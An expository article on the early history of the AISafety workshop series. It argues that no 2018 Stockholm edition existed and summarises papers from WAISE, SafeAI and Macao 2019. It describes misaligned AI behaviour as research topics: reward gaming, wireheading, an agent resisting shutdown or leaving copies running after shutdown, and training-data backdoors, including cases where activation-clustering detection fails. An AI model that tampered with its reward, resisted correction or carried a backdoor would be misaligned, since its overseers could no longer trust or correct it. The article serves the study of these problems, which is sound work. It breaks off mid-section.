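# AISafety 2018 in Stockholm: what the record shows, and how the AISafety workshops began

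## Was there an AISafety workshop in Stockholm in July 2018?

The record shows no AISafety workshop in Stockholm in July 2018. AISafety is a series of workshops on how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not cause serious harm. It takes place at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the main AI research conferences. IJCAI did meet in Stockholm that month, but its programme lists no AISafety workshop. The earliest one on record met in Macao in August 2019, and the organisers called the next edition their second.

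### How workshops worked in Stockholm

A co-located workshop is a small meeting within a larger conference. The conference provides rooms and registration, but the workshop has its own reviewers, and its organisers choose the topic, invite speakers and decide which papers to accept. Researchers tend to bring early results and position papers to workshops, and a new subject often has a workshop years before it has a conference of its own.

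Workshop papers usually stay out of the conference's own published proceedings, so the organisers have to find another outlet. Many choose CEUR-WS, a free online publisher that gives each workshop a numbered volume. *Proceedings of the Linguistic and Cognitive Approaches To Dialog Agents Workshop* (Rzepka, Vallverdú and Wlodarczyk, 2018), from a Stockholm workshop on dialogue systems, is volume 2202. The page *Location and Registration*, from a Stockholm workshop on interpretable machine learning, links to accepted papers on a preprint server. The organisers of GiMLi, a workshop on geometry in machine learning also held in Stockholm, announced that they would publish no proceedings. A workshop without proceedings leaves little trace in bibliographies, even if many people attended.

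Unusually, IJCAI met jointly in 2018 with the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), as part of a larger event, the Federated AI Meeting (FAIM). IJCAI (2018) announced FAIM for 9 to 19 July at the Stockholmsmässan exhibition centre. FAIM also included the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) and two smaller meetings. AAMAS's *Chairs’ Welcome* (2018) called FAIM the "inaugural" federated meeting.

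IJCAI-ECAI, ICML and AAMAS pooled their workshops into one programme, which ran from Friday 13 to Sunday 15 July. IJCAI published the joint call for proposals, which were due on 10 January, with decisions due on 29 January. The organisers warned that lack of space would make selection "unusually competitive". They favoured proposals that would draw people from several of the conferences, and they expected to merge overlapping ones. According to ICML's *FAIM Federated Ticket Information*, a ticket to the ICML workshops gave access to every FAIM workshop on the Saturday and Sunday. An AI safety workshop with organisers from any of the three conferences would therefore have belonged on the joint programme, so that is the natural place to look for one.

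### The evidence against a 2018 edition

The official list, IJCAI's *Workshops*, runs from W01 to W66 and gives a date and a room for each entry. No entry is called AISafety, and the only title containing the word "safety" is for a workshop on deep learning in safety-critical engineering. This is strong evidence that there was no AISafety workshop, because people needed the list to find the rooms, and organisers would have had good reason to get a missing entry added.

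IJCAI's conference timetable has no AISafety workshop either. It covers tutorials, panels and special sessions as well as workshops, so a safety meeting under another heading ought to appear there. The timetable is not fully independent of the list, since IJCAI produced both, but they differ in small ways (workshop W10 is in room B2 on the list and room A9 in the timetable), which suggests that somebody revised at least one of them separately. AISafety is also absent from ICML's own copy of the joint programme.

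Bibliographic evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. dblp, a large computer science bibliography, has a series page titled *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, whose earliest entry is the Macao workshop of 11–12 August 2019. All five editions on the page, from 2019 to 2023, published their proceedings with CEUR-WS. A 2018 edition that did the same would very probably be listed too, but one without proceedings, like GiMLi, would not.

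The organisers' own numbering fills much of that gap and is the best evidence of when the series began. Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2020), in *The IJCAI-PRICAI-20 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (AISafety 2020)*, introduced their event as the "Second Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety". With Macao as the first, that numbering leaves no room for a Stockholm workshop. Six of the eight people who signed this preface had also edited the Macao proceedings, so they would have known about an earlier edition. They might have chosen not to count an informal gathering, but it is hard to see why they would leave out a full workshop with a call for papers and a programme.

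A report from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats of civilisational collapse and human extinction, is much weaker evidence. One of the centre's researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later co-edited the Macao proceedings. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2018) reported on its work from May to November 2018 and listed a July workshop on decision theory and AI in Munich, several autumn events, and a planned AI safety workshop at the AAAI conference in January. It listed no workshop in Stockholm. But the centre said only that its programme had "included" these events, so the list may be incomplete. According to EasyChair's *AEGAP 2018*, a page on a website that organisers use to collect submissions, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin of the same centre helped to organise a workshop in Stockholm on general-purpose AI. The centre's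 list omits that workshop, so it could have omitted an AISafety workshop there too.

### The missing number W40

The official list skips only one number, W40. The timetable has no W40 either, and ICML's copy has no extra title at that point. The title of W40 remains unknown, but the titles from W21 onwards are in alphabetical order, so it must have come between "Federated AI for Robotics Workshop" and "First international workshop on socio-cognitive systems".

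This excludes the most obvious names. "AISafety", "Artificial Intelligence Safety" and "Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety" would all belong in parts of the list where no number is missing. So would a title like the one used in Macao. EasyChair's *AISafety 2019* gives that event's full name as "The IJCAI-19 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety", and its 2018 equivalent would have been among the titles that begin with "The", where the numbering is also unbroken. "First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety" would fit the gap, but so would a first international workshop on almost any subject beginning with a letter from A to S.

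Most likely, organisers withdrew W40 or merged it with another workshop after IJCAI had assigned the numbers. The list that IJCAI published for its 2017 conference has similar gaps, at numbers 4 and 14. Even if W40 began as a proposal on AI safety, it had no date or room in the final programme.

A withdrawn or rejected proposal therefore remains possible, as does an informal meeting, though neither would count as an edition of the series. Several people who later ran AISafety had reason to be in Stockholm that week, and an informal meeting would not appear in any programme.

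### The safety research that was in Stockholm

Safety was on the programme under other names. The closest match in title was DISE1, which Mariam Kiran of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Samir Khan of the University of Tokyo organised on Sunday 15 July. The schedule on EasyChair's *DISE1* lists twelve talks. The first, by Hiroshi Kuwajima and two co-authors, was on open problems in the quality assurance of safety-critical machine learning. In the afternoon, Shalini Ghosh and five co-authors had a paper on neural networks for control under safety constraints. Most of the other ten papers were about using machine learning to monitor other systems, for example to detect anomalies in a water treatment plant, predict the remaining life of machine parts, or identify malware and fraudulent payments. A year later, the AISafety organisers started from the opposite concern, that traditional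 safety engineering does not suit machines that learn.

A second strand of work concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines as an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. This survey was the most substantial piece of AI safety writing on the Stockholm programme, and it appeared in the main IJCAI proceedings rather than at a workshop.

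The review first addresses why anyone should study the safety of something that does not exist and perhaps never will. Everitt and colleagues answer that people routinely take precautions against unlikely disasters, such as by making buildings earthquake-proof, and that controlling machines smarter than their makers is an interesting scientific question in itself. They then argue for concern in three steps. First, they measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. Second, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal, so a system will not acquire good goals simply by improving. Third, they argue that very different goals tend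 to call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

Everitt and colleagues compared the research agendas of several institutes, among them DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found that some groups of problems kept returning:

- Value specification: how to get an AGI to work towards the right goals. This includes reward gaming, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
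- Reliability: how to make a system keep the goals its designers gave it, even if it can modify itself.
- Corrigibility: whether a system will cooperate when people try to repair a mistake in its design.
- Security: how to protect a system against adversaries.
- Safe learning: how a system can avoid fatal errors while it is still learning.
- Intelligibility: how to build systems whose decisions people can understand.
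- Societal consequences: the legal, economic, political and military effects of AGI.

They also described problems that had received less attention. For instance, an AGI might create copies of itself or other helpers to work on its task, and these could keep running after people shut down the original.

The review includes a dissenting view from the researcher Eric Drexler, who had argued that very capable AI need not be an agent with long-term plans, and that a collection of specialised tools could bring much of the benefit with less of the danger. Everitt and colleagues cite the worry that competing developers would find it too tempting to turn their tools into agents. The review does not settle this disagreement. Much of the argument for AGI risk depends on it, because an AI system that pursues no long-term goal has much less reason to resist correction. The review covers the field as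 of May 2018, when Everitt and colleagues could still describe existing AI systems as able to solve "only narrow sets of tasks". The expert surveys they collected put the median date for human-level or superhuman AI between 2040 and 2061.

One of the joint workshops, Goal Specifications for Reinforcement Learning, on the morning of Saturday 14 July, seems from its name to have been entirely about value specification. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its designers must therefore express what they want as a number, and any mismatch between the two can lead to reward gaming.

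AEGAP, the workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin helped to organise, met on the Sunday and was about AGI itself. Its name stands for Architectures and Evaluation for Generality, Autonomy and Progress in AI. It combined three smaller workshops, the kind of merger the joint call had encouraged. Safety was a minor part of its call for papers. The organisers wrote that they wanted AI that understands its users and their values, but risk appears only once in their long list of topics, at the end of an item on forecasting.

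At least one AEGAP paper did take safety as its starting point. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) observed that researchers usually define AGI vaguely or test it by running a finished system on a set of tasks. They proposed to begin with a list of requirements, as software engineers do, and to draw that list from the real job of air traffic control. They focused on managing the flow of arriving aircraft while keeping them a minimum distance apart. Human controllers already do this work, so a machine able to learn anything a human can would have to be able to do it too. Bieger and Thórisson therefore reasoned that whatever the job requires is also a requirement for AGI.

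Air traffic control tolerates no major errors, and its rules can change from one day to the next. Bieger and Thórisson pointed out that controllers might refuse even a system with a better statistical record than their own if they could not be sure how it would fail. They concluded that an AI system would have to take on the work one task at a time, beside a human operator. From this they derived four groups of requirements. The system must learn from many kinds of teaching, including examples, rewards, demonstrations and explanations. It must build new skills on old ones without forgetting. People must be able to understand how it reaches its decisions. And it must be flexible, meaning that the operator can switch off any single task it has learned, it calls for a human when its confidence is low, and it adapts almost at once to changes such as a new minimum distance between aircraft.

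Bieger and Thórisson checked several common approaches against the list, and only some of the architectures that aim at general intelligence met the requirements. This result calls for caution because they judged each system from its design, without running it. Their method shows what an architecture should be able to do, but not how well it would handle real aircraft. The reasoning from the job to AGI also has a weak point, since humans needing certain abilities for a task does not prove that every machine would need them, and programs have often matched people at a task by different means. Even if that reasoning fails, the list can still serve as an account of what would make a learning system acceptable in a dangerous workplace.

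On Wednesday 18 July, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought AI safety to the main conference's larger audience with an invited talk, *Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence*. According to an attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), Tegmark connected the two ideas in the title by saying that the better people understand how AI systems work, the better their chance of steering them. He also mentioned an AI safety research programme, funded by Elon Musk, that had given out more than $2 million. The attendee wrote the notes in the evening and mixed in personal reflections, so they are a better guide to the talk's subject than to its exact argument.

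The same attendee heard Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, ask the next day whether robots should be obedient. She answered that people sometimes give orders that do not match what they really want, and that a robot that works out their preferences can then do better than one that simply obeys. This bears directly on corrigibility, because a robot that sets aside orders for its user's good may also set aside a correction, which is dangerous when the robot has misread the user.

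### Where the idea of a 2018 edition may come from

We can only guess how Stockholm became associated with the series. A different AI safety workshop met in Sweden that year. Alexander (2018) announced it in *Call for Papers* for 18 September in Västerås, about 100 kilometres from Stockholm. Someone who remembered an AI safety workshop in Sweden in 2018 could easily have assigned it to the much larger conference in the capital. The joint conference may also have caused the confusion. IJCAI and ECAI combined again in Vienna in 2022, and AISafety met there, so a reference to AISafety at IJCAI-ECAI is correct for 2022 but wrong for 2018. AEGAP may have added to the confusion, because two of its seventeen organisers, Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, were among the editors of the Macao proceedings a year later.

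## Which AI safety workshops came just before the series?

Two workshops that shared organisers with AISafety met in the year before Macao. The First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) met in Västerås on 18 September 2018, and SafeAI met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute, helped to organise both and then co-edited the Macao proceedings. He was the only member of the WAISE organising committee who co-edited them.

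### WAISE and the missing specification

WAISE was part of SAFECOMP, a yearly conference on the safety, reliability and security of computer systems, usually those in cars, aircraft, railways and industrial machinery. Espinoza organised the workshop with Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. The six members of its steering committee rarely appeared on the same conference programme. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville did research on advanced AI. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles. The other two members were Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria.

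Safety engineers find hazards in a system, reduce them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They normally start from a written description of what the system should do. For a railway signalling system, they can write down that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, trace that rule to the code that enforces it, and test or prove that the code works. A neural network that recognises pedestrians contains no such rule. Developers use machine learning for this task because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and every light. They supply labelled examples, and training turns these into a very large set of numbers. An engineer can measure how often the network is right on a sample of images, but cannot identify which part of it meets a given requirement, or be sure that the sample resembles the streets where a car using the network will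 drive.

In *WAISE 2018*, Faria (2018) forwarded the organisers' call for papers to a mailing list on system safety. The organisers wrote that machine learning was replacing "system modelling and programming", and that the resulting models were hard to inspect. They thought the difficulty was greatest for systems that also act on their own, such as autonomous vehicles and care robots. Their list of topics shows that they hoped AI researchers would offer ways to predict a system's behaviour, keep verifying the system as it changes, monitor it while it runs and have it explain its decisions.

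According to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018), WAISE had 17 papers in six sessions, and each session ended with a debate. Koopman gave the keynote, on autonomous vehicles, and François Terrier spoke about qualifying machine learning components for safety-critical use. Six of the 17 titles mention driving or autonomous vehicles. But Yampolskiy and two co-authors wrote about a "psychopathological approach" to the safety of AI and AGI, and another group wrote about the neuropsychology of human values. Springer published the papers with those of the other four SAFECOMP workshops in volume 11094 of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science.

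### SafeAI and its call for papers

Five weeks after WAISE, Gleirscher sent the call for SafeAI to the same mailing list (*CfP*, 2018). The new workshop was part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), so safety engineers would now be attending an AI researchers' conference. Espinoza had four new co-organisers: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed Martin. All of them except Castillo-Effen also edited the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, from Macao, with Espinoza. SafeAI therefore shared far more of its people with AISafety than WAISE did.

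The subject matter changed less. The SafeAI organisers listed 18 topics, and 15 of them repeat or condense entries among the 29 in the WAISE call, often word for word. These are some of the topics that the calls shared and some that they did not:

| Topic | WAISE 2018 | SafeAI 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards and certification | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring a system while it runs | Yes | Yes |
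| Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Corrigibility and interruptibility | No | Yes |
| Safety of AGI | No | Yes |
| Evaluation platforms for AI safety | No | Yes |
| Alignment of values and of goals | Yes | No |
| Weaponisation | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic bias | Yes | No |

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system when people lack the time or expertise to check everything it does. Both calls list it directly after standards and certification. The two subjects are related because people who certify products and people who supervise AI systems both need evidence about behaviour they cannot fully examine.

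The table also shows that the WAISE call listed scalable oversight, reward hacking (which Everitt and colleagues called reward gaming) and value alignment before the Cambridge and Valencia researchers joined. This is evidence against the idea that those researchers brought long-term concerns to a group of engineers. SafeAI added AGI and corrigibility but no longer listed alignment as a separate topic. Its organisers were more open about wanting to join the two sides, writing that "we must also bridge short-term with long-term issues".

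CSER's *SafeAI 2019*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports 22 papers. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists them as twelve session papers, nine short poster papers and one invited paper. The keynote speakers were Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova. Several people, including Yampolskiy and Rob Ashmore, had papers at both workshops. Koopman, who had given a keynote at WAISE, had a paper on automated driving at SafeAI.

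Two of the organisers co-wrote a paper that tried to combine the fields. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observed that safety researchers usually studied one danger in one kind of system, such as whether people can interrupt a reinforcement learning agent. They instead listed properties that AI systems can have and asked how each might affect safety. Some properties come from the literature on advanced AI, such as whether a system has a model of itself or is disposed to modify itself. Others are familiar to safety engineers, such as whether people rely on the system to prevent harm, in which case it needs a fail-safe and spare capacity. A few belong to both groups. For example, a system that runs for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its specification and to carry out a long-term strategy that its operator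 has overlooked.

### Eckersley's case against fixed objectives

The engineers at WAISE were dealing with systems whose behaviour nobody had specified. In SafeAI's invited paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley argued that for decisions about human lives there may be no satisfactory goal to specify. Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was thinking of systems such as autonomous weapons and software that allocates medical care.

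Most machine learning systems pursue an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes and therefore ranks any two of them. Philosophers have proved that every complete ranking of possible populations violates some strong moral intuition. Eckersley's simplest example, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions that lead in a circle:

1. Start with a population whose members are all equally and extremely happy. Make them happier still, and add a group of people whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so the outcome should be no worse.
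2. Now give everyone the same welfare, just above that of the added group. If the group was large enough, the gain in equality should make this at least as good.
3. Make everyone slightly happier. This is plainly better.
4. The result is an enormous population whose lives are all still barely worth living. But the last condition is that some extremely happy population is at least as good as any population of that kind, and we could have started with that one.

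By the first three steps the final population is better than the original, and by the fourth it is not.

Eckersley considered several ways to avoid the conflict. Learning the objective from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking, because people's judgements about pairs of outcomes contain the same conflict. Setting an exchange rate between total and average welfare fails because one can dominate the other as the population grows. Some philosophers reject one of the conditions, but Eckersley thought it irresponsible for a designer to do so while there was so little agreement about which one to reject.

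The proposal was to make the objective itself uncertain, for instance by treating some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. Eckersley proved that one such gap is never enough to break the circle, because the missing comparison follows from the others. At least two comparisons must therefore be uncertain.

Alternatively, a system could assign a probability to each comparison. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of the *n* comparisons in a circle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/*n* or more. In the four-step example, some condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated, whatever probabilities the designer chooses. Eckersley suggested that such a system could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a human.

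The proofs apply only to those who accept all the conditions, and someone willing to give up the fourth can keep a complete ranking. Eckersley closes with two more speculative conjectures, which the theorems do not establish. The first is that a powerful agent with a certain, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, since they might get in its way. The second is that an agent with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the others threaten a wide range of possible goals. But even an agent that is unsure of its goal could seek resources and resist shutdown, as Everitt and colleagues expected agents with very different goals to do.

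### The prize-winning paper on backdoors

The best paper award went to a team from IBM Research for *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, in this case by tampering with its training data. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker and label them as speed limits. The trained network will still recognise normal stop signs, so it will do well on standard tests, but it will mistake any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit.

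Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network puts real speed limit signs and stickered stop signs in the same class for different reasons. The difference should be visible in its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it processes an image. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
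3. Sort these records by class and compress each one to ten numbers.
4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even when the data are clean. The check that worked best was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and then have it classify the examples left out. The new network still classifies most real speed limit signs as speed limits, but it classifies stickered stop signs as stop signs because it has never learned to associate the sticker with speed limits.

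A faster check is to compare cluster sizes, since poisoned examples tend to form a small cluster and clean classes tend to split more evenly. But this can mislead. In the team's own figures, one clean class of handwritten digits split 70 to 30, almost the same as the 71 to 29 split in a class of warning signs where 30% of the examples were poisoned.

On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the method sorted poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images instead of the network's activations gave only 58.6%. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of a review. The method also worked when the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to make natural variation look more like poison. To repair a digit network, they gave the poisoned examples their correct labels and continued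 training. This took 14 passes through those examples, compared with 80 through the full dataset when they retrained from scratch.

These results date from 2018 and were obtained under favourable conditions, with conspicuous triggers and about 10% or more of the targeted class poisoned. Later tests have been mixed. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) found that the method caught over 99% of poisoned chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it caught 92% of poisoned images when 1% of the data was poisoned and 96% at 5%, but none at 10%, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

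The likely cause is the size check. Tamang's program flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class, but at the highest poisoning rate, half of the targeted class was poisoned. Tamang did not inspect the clusters to confirm this or try the retraining check that Chen and colleagues preferred, so the original version might have done better.

Less conspicuous attacks are a more basic problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images no longer separate well when the trigger is as small as a single pixel. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) removed the trigger and poisoned the training data with insecure code that did the same job as the secure version. Activation clustering then reached an F1 score of at most 0.40, where 1 means finding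 every poisoned example with no false alarms. This was a harder task than the one Chen and colleagues set themselves, because their method depends on the trigger showing up in the activations.

Researchers still use the method as one component among several. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a newer defence, runs it alongside a second detector and treats anything that either one flags as suspicious. The observation behind the method also seems to carry over to language models. In the *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) experiments, inputs with triggers formed separate clusters inside a poisoned chatbot model. But the 2018 method is harder to apply to language models because it needs the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that auditors of a publicly released language model often have no access to that data, and that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part.

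## What happened at the first AISafety workshop, in Macao in 2019?

The first AISafety workshop met on 11 and 12 August 2019, a little over six months after SafeAI. IJCAI was in Macao from 10 to 16 August. The organisers reserved the first day for papers and the second for a discussion of what the field of AI safety should include.

Four of the eight organisers (Espinoza, Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) came from SafeAI. The other four were Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Freddy Lécué of the technology company Thales in Canada, Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre at Cambridge, sponsored the event.

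The organisers posed ten questions in their call for papers on EasyChair. Some were practical, such as how to engineer trustworthy software architectures and what industry had learned so far. Others were more speculative, such as whether engineers need to specify a "bounded morality" for AI systems and how a system's capability and generality affect its risk. Authors could send a technical paper of six or seven pages, a shorter position paper or a one-page talk proposal. Two or three reviewers read each paper under single-blind review, so they knew who had written it. To leave time for debate, the organisers planned short pitches followed by a panel with all the speakers in a session.

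dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists 21 papers: one invited paper, 13 in four sessions and seven posters. CEUR-WS published them as volume 2419 on 30 July, twelve days before the workshop. The sessions were on safe learning (two papers), reinforcement learning safety (four), autonomous vehicles (three), and value alignment, ethics and bias (four). The vehicle papers were about image recognition under natural disturbances, uncertainty in perception, and ways to identify safety violations. In the ethics session, Holly Wilson and Andreas Theodorou, one of the WAISE organisers, had a paper on how people perceive moral decisions in driving dilemmas. Tom Everitt, who had surveyed AGI safety for the Stockholm conference, returned with three co-authors and a paper that used causal diagrams to compare proposals for safe AGI.

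### Penalties for side effects

Many of the reinforcement learning papers were about rewards that leave something out. If designers reward a robot only for cleaning a room, it has no reason to avoid hurting the cat. They could add a penalty for that, but they cannot list everything a robot might damage. Two papers therefore proposed general penalties for side effects.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues measured how easily an agent can reach other situations from its current one. A situation that takes *n* steps to reach scores γ to the power *n*, where γ is just below 1. If γ is 0.9, a situation one step away scores 0.9, one ten steps away scores about 0.35, and one the agent can never reach scores 0. If the agent breaks a vase, every situation with that vase intact drops to 0. The method penalizes the agent for such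 drops, relative to the scores if it had done nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had a paper in the same session, which they also released as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They asked how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function.
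2. For each goal, estimate how much reward the agent could obtain if it took the proposed action and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
3. Make the same estimate for a baseline action, such as doing nothing.
4. Add up the absolute differences and divide by a scale, for instance the total for the baseline.
5. Multiply the result by a constant, λ, and subtract it from the reward for the main task.

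Because the differences are absolute, the agent is penalised for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This is relevant to the worry that agents with very different goals would all seek resources, since hoarding resources would raise the penalty. According to the abstract, reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were random. The likely reason is that drastic actions affect an agent's prospects for almost any goal, so the designers do not have to guess which goals matter. Variants also compared favourably with a reachability method.

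Those tests took place in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares and a program can estimate the value of every action. Choosing λ is also difficult, because a low value gives little protection and a high one can stop the agent from doing its job. Researchers are still working on both problems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the estimates with scores of any kind and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

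### The robot and the cat

One poster, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), proposed a way to protect other agents in particular. It was inspired by the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you". The method builds on a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring.

Their program first trains such a network on the robot's own rewards. It then constructs a situation in which the robot and the other agent have swapped places, and uses the same network to estimate how well the robot would do there. A second network learns a weighted average of the two estimates and chooses the robot's actions. The weight on the robot's own prospects is called its selfishness. When selfishness is 1, the robot is an ordinary DQN, and when it is 0, only the estimate for the other agent counts.

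In the first experiment, a robot shared a gridworld with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it remained in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended the episode, while a harmed cat disappeared. An ordinary DQN could therefore gain by harming the cat, since nothing else in the gridworld could harm the robot. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time. They did eventually find ways to stay safe without harming it.

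The second experiment had nine batteries, which a robot could collect or leave for a human. The first battery each of them collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4 points and the human none, whereas a split of five and four would give them 4.0 and 3.4. As selfishness fell, the robot left more batteries. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer than the human.

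Bussmann and colleagues also trained ordinary DQNs with penalties written for each task, such as 100 points for harming the cat, and this too reduced the harm. The empathic method has the advantage that designers don't have to anticipate the particular harm. But it still needed handwritten code to locate the other agent and swap the positions, and in the first experiment that code worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight.

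A deeper limitation is that the robot judges others by its own rewards. Bussmann and colleagues gave the example of a robot rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy. They expected the approach to work best for preventing physical harm, which is bad for most embodied agents, and suggested combining it with methods that learn what others want.

### Wireheading

Even a complete reward function can fail if the agent interferes with it. Another poster, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), defined wireheading as an agent corrupting its own internal structure to obtain the maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. The name comes from experiments in which researchers put electrodes into rodents' brains to stimulate "reward" directly. For example, a cleaning robot might earn more reward the less dirt it observes,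 and store that reward as a number in its memory. If it can edit its memory, it can write in the highest possible number and leave the room dirty.

This cannot happen in the usual mathematical models of an agent. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, pointed out, these treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment, so its actions cannot reach its own workings. A real computer is part of the world that it acts on. Majha and colleagues added the agent's internal parts to the model one at a time and found six that it might change:

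| Part | What a cleaning robot might do | Simulated in 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward | Yes |
| Reward function | Change the rule so that every room earns full reward | Yes |
| Observation | Replace its camera image with one of a clean room | Yes |
| Observation function | Change its vision software so that every room looks clean | Yes |
| Belief | Edit its memory to record that the room is clean | No |
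| Belief update rule | Treat any evidence as a sign that the room is clean | No |

Whether the robot gains from a change depends on how its reward is calculated. If the reward were calculated from the true state of the room, false images would gain the robot nothing. In practice, a reward function has access only to observations, so false images do raise the reward. Other researchers had suggested basing the reward on the robot's beliefs instead. A robot that closed its eyes would then gain nothing, because it would still believe the dirt was there. Majha and colleagues objected that beliefs are also stored somewhere, and that a sufficiently sophisticated robot could edit them.

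Majha and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator described in *AIXIjs* (2017). The simulated agent approximates AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that plans perfectly with unlimited computing power. It moves around a grid looking for a square that dispenses rewards. The simulator already had a blue square that replaced all later rewards with a number of about 10<sup>16</sup>. The researchers added versions that changed the reward function, the observations or the observation function. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue square, while weaker ones sometimes didn't.

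This result was almost certain in advance, since an agent built to maximise reward will take a huge reward if it finds one. The experiment was useful for checking that each of the four routes gives a planning agent the incentive that the diagrams predict. It could not show whether an agent would work out how to tamper with itself, because the blue square made the change for the agent.

Later work divided the subject differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for direct tampering with the reward signal, the first row of the table, and uses separate names for tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a more general argument for expecting the behaviour. When people send an agent a reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward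 satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because in the agent's experience the thing that satisfied them and the sending of the reward always occur together.

Experiments with language models came later. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition the models graded their own answers and received the grade as their reward, and in another they still graded themselves but the reward depended on an outside measure of quality. Any difference between the conditions must come from the models' control over the reward.

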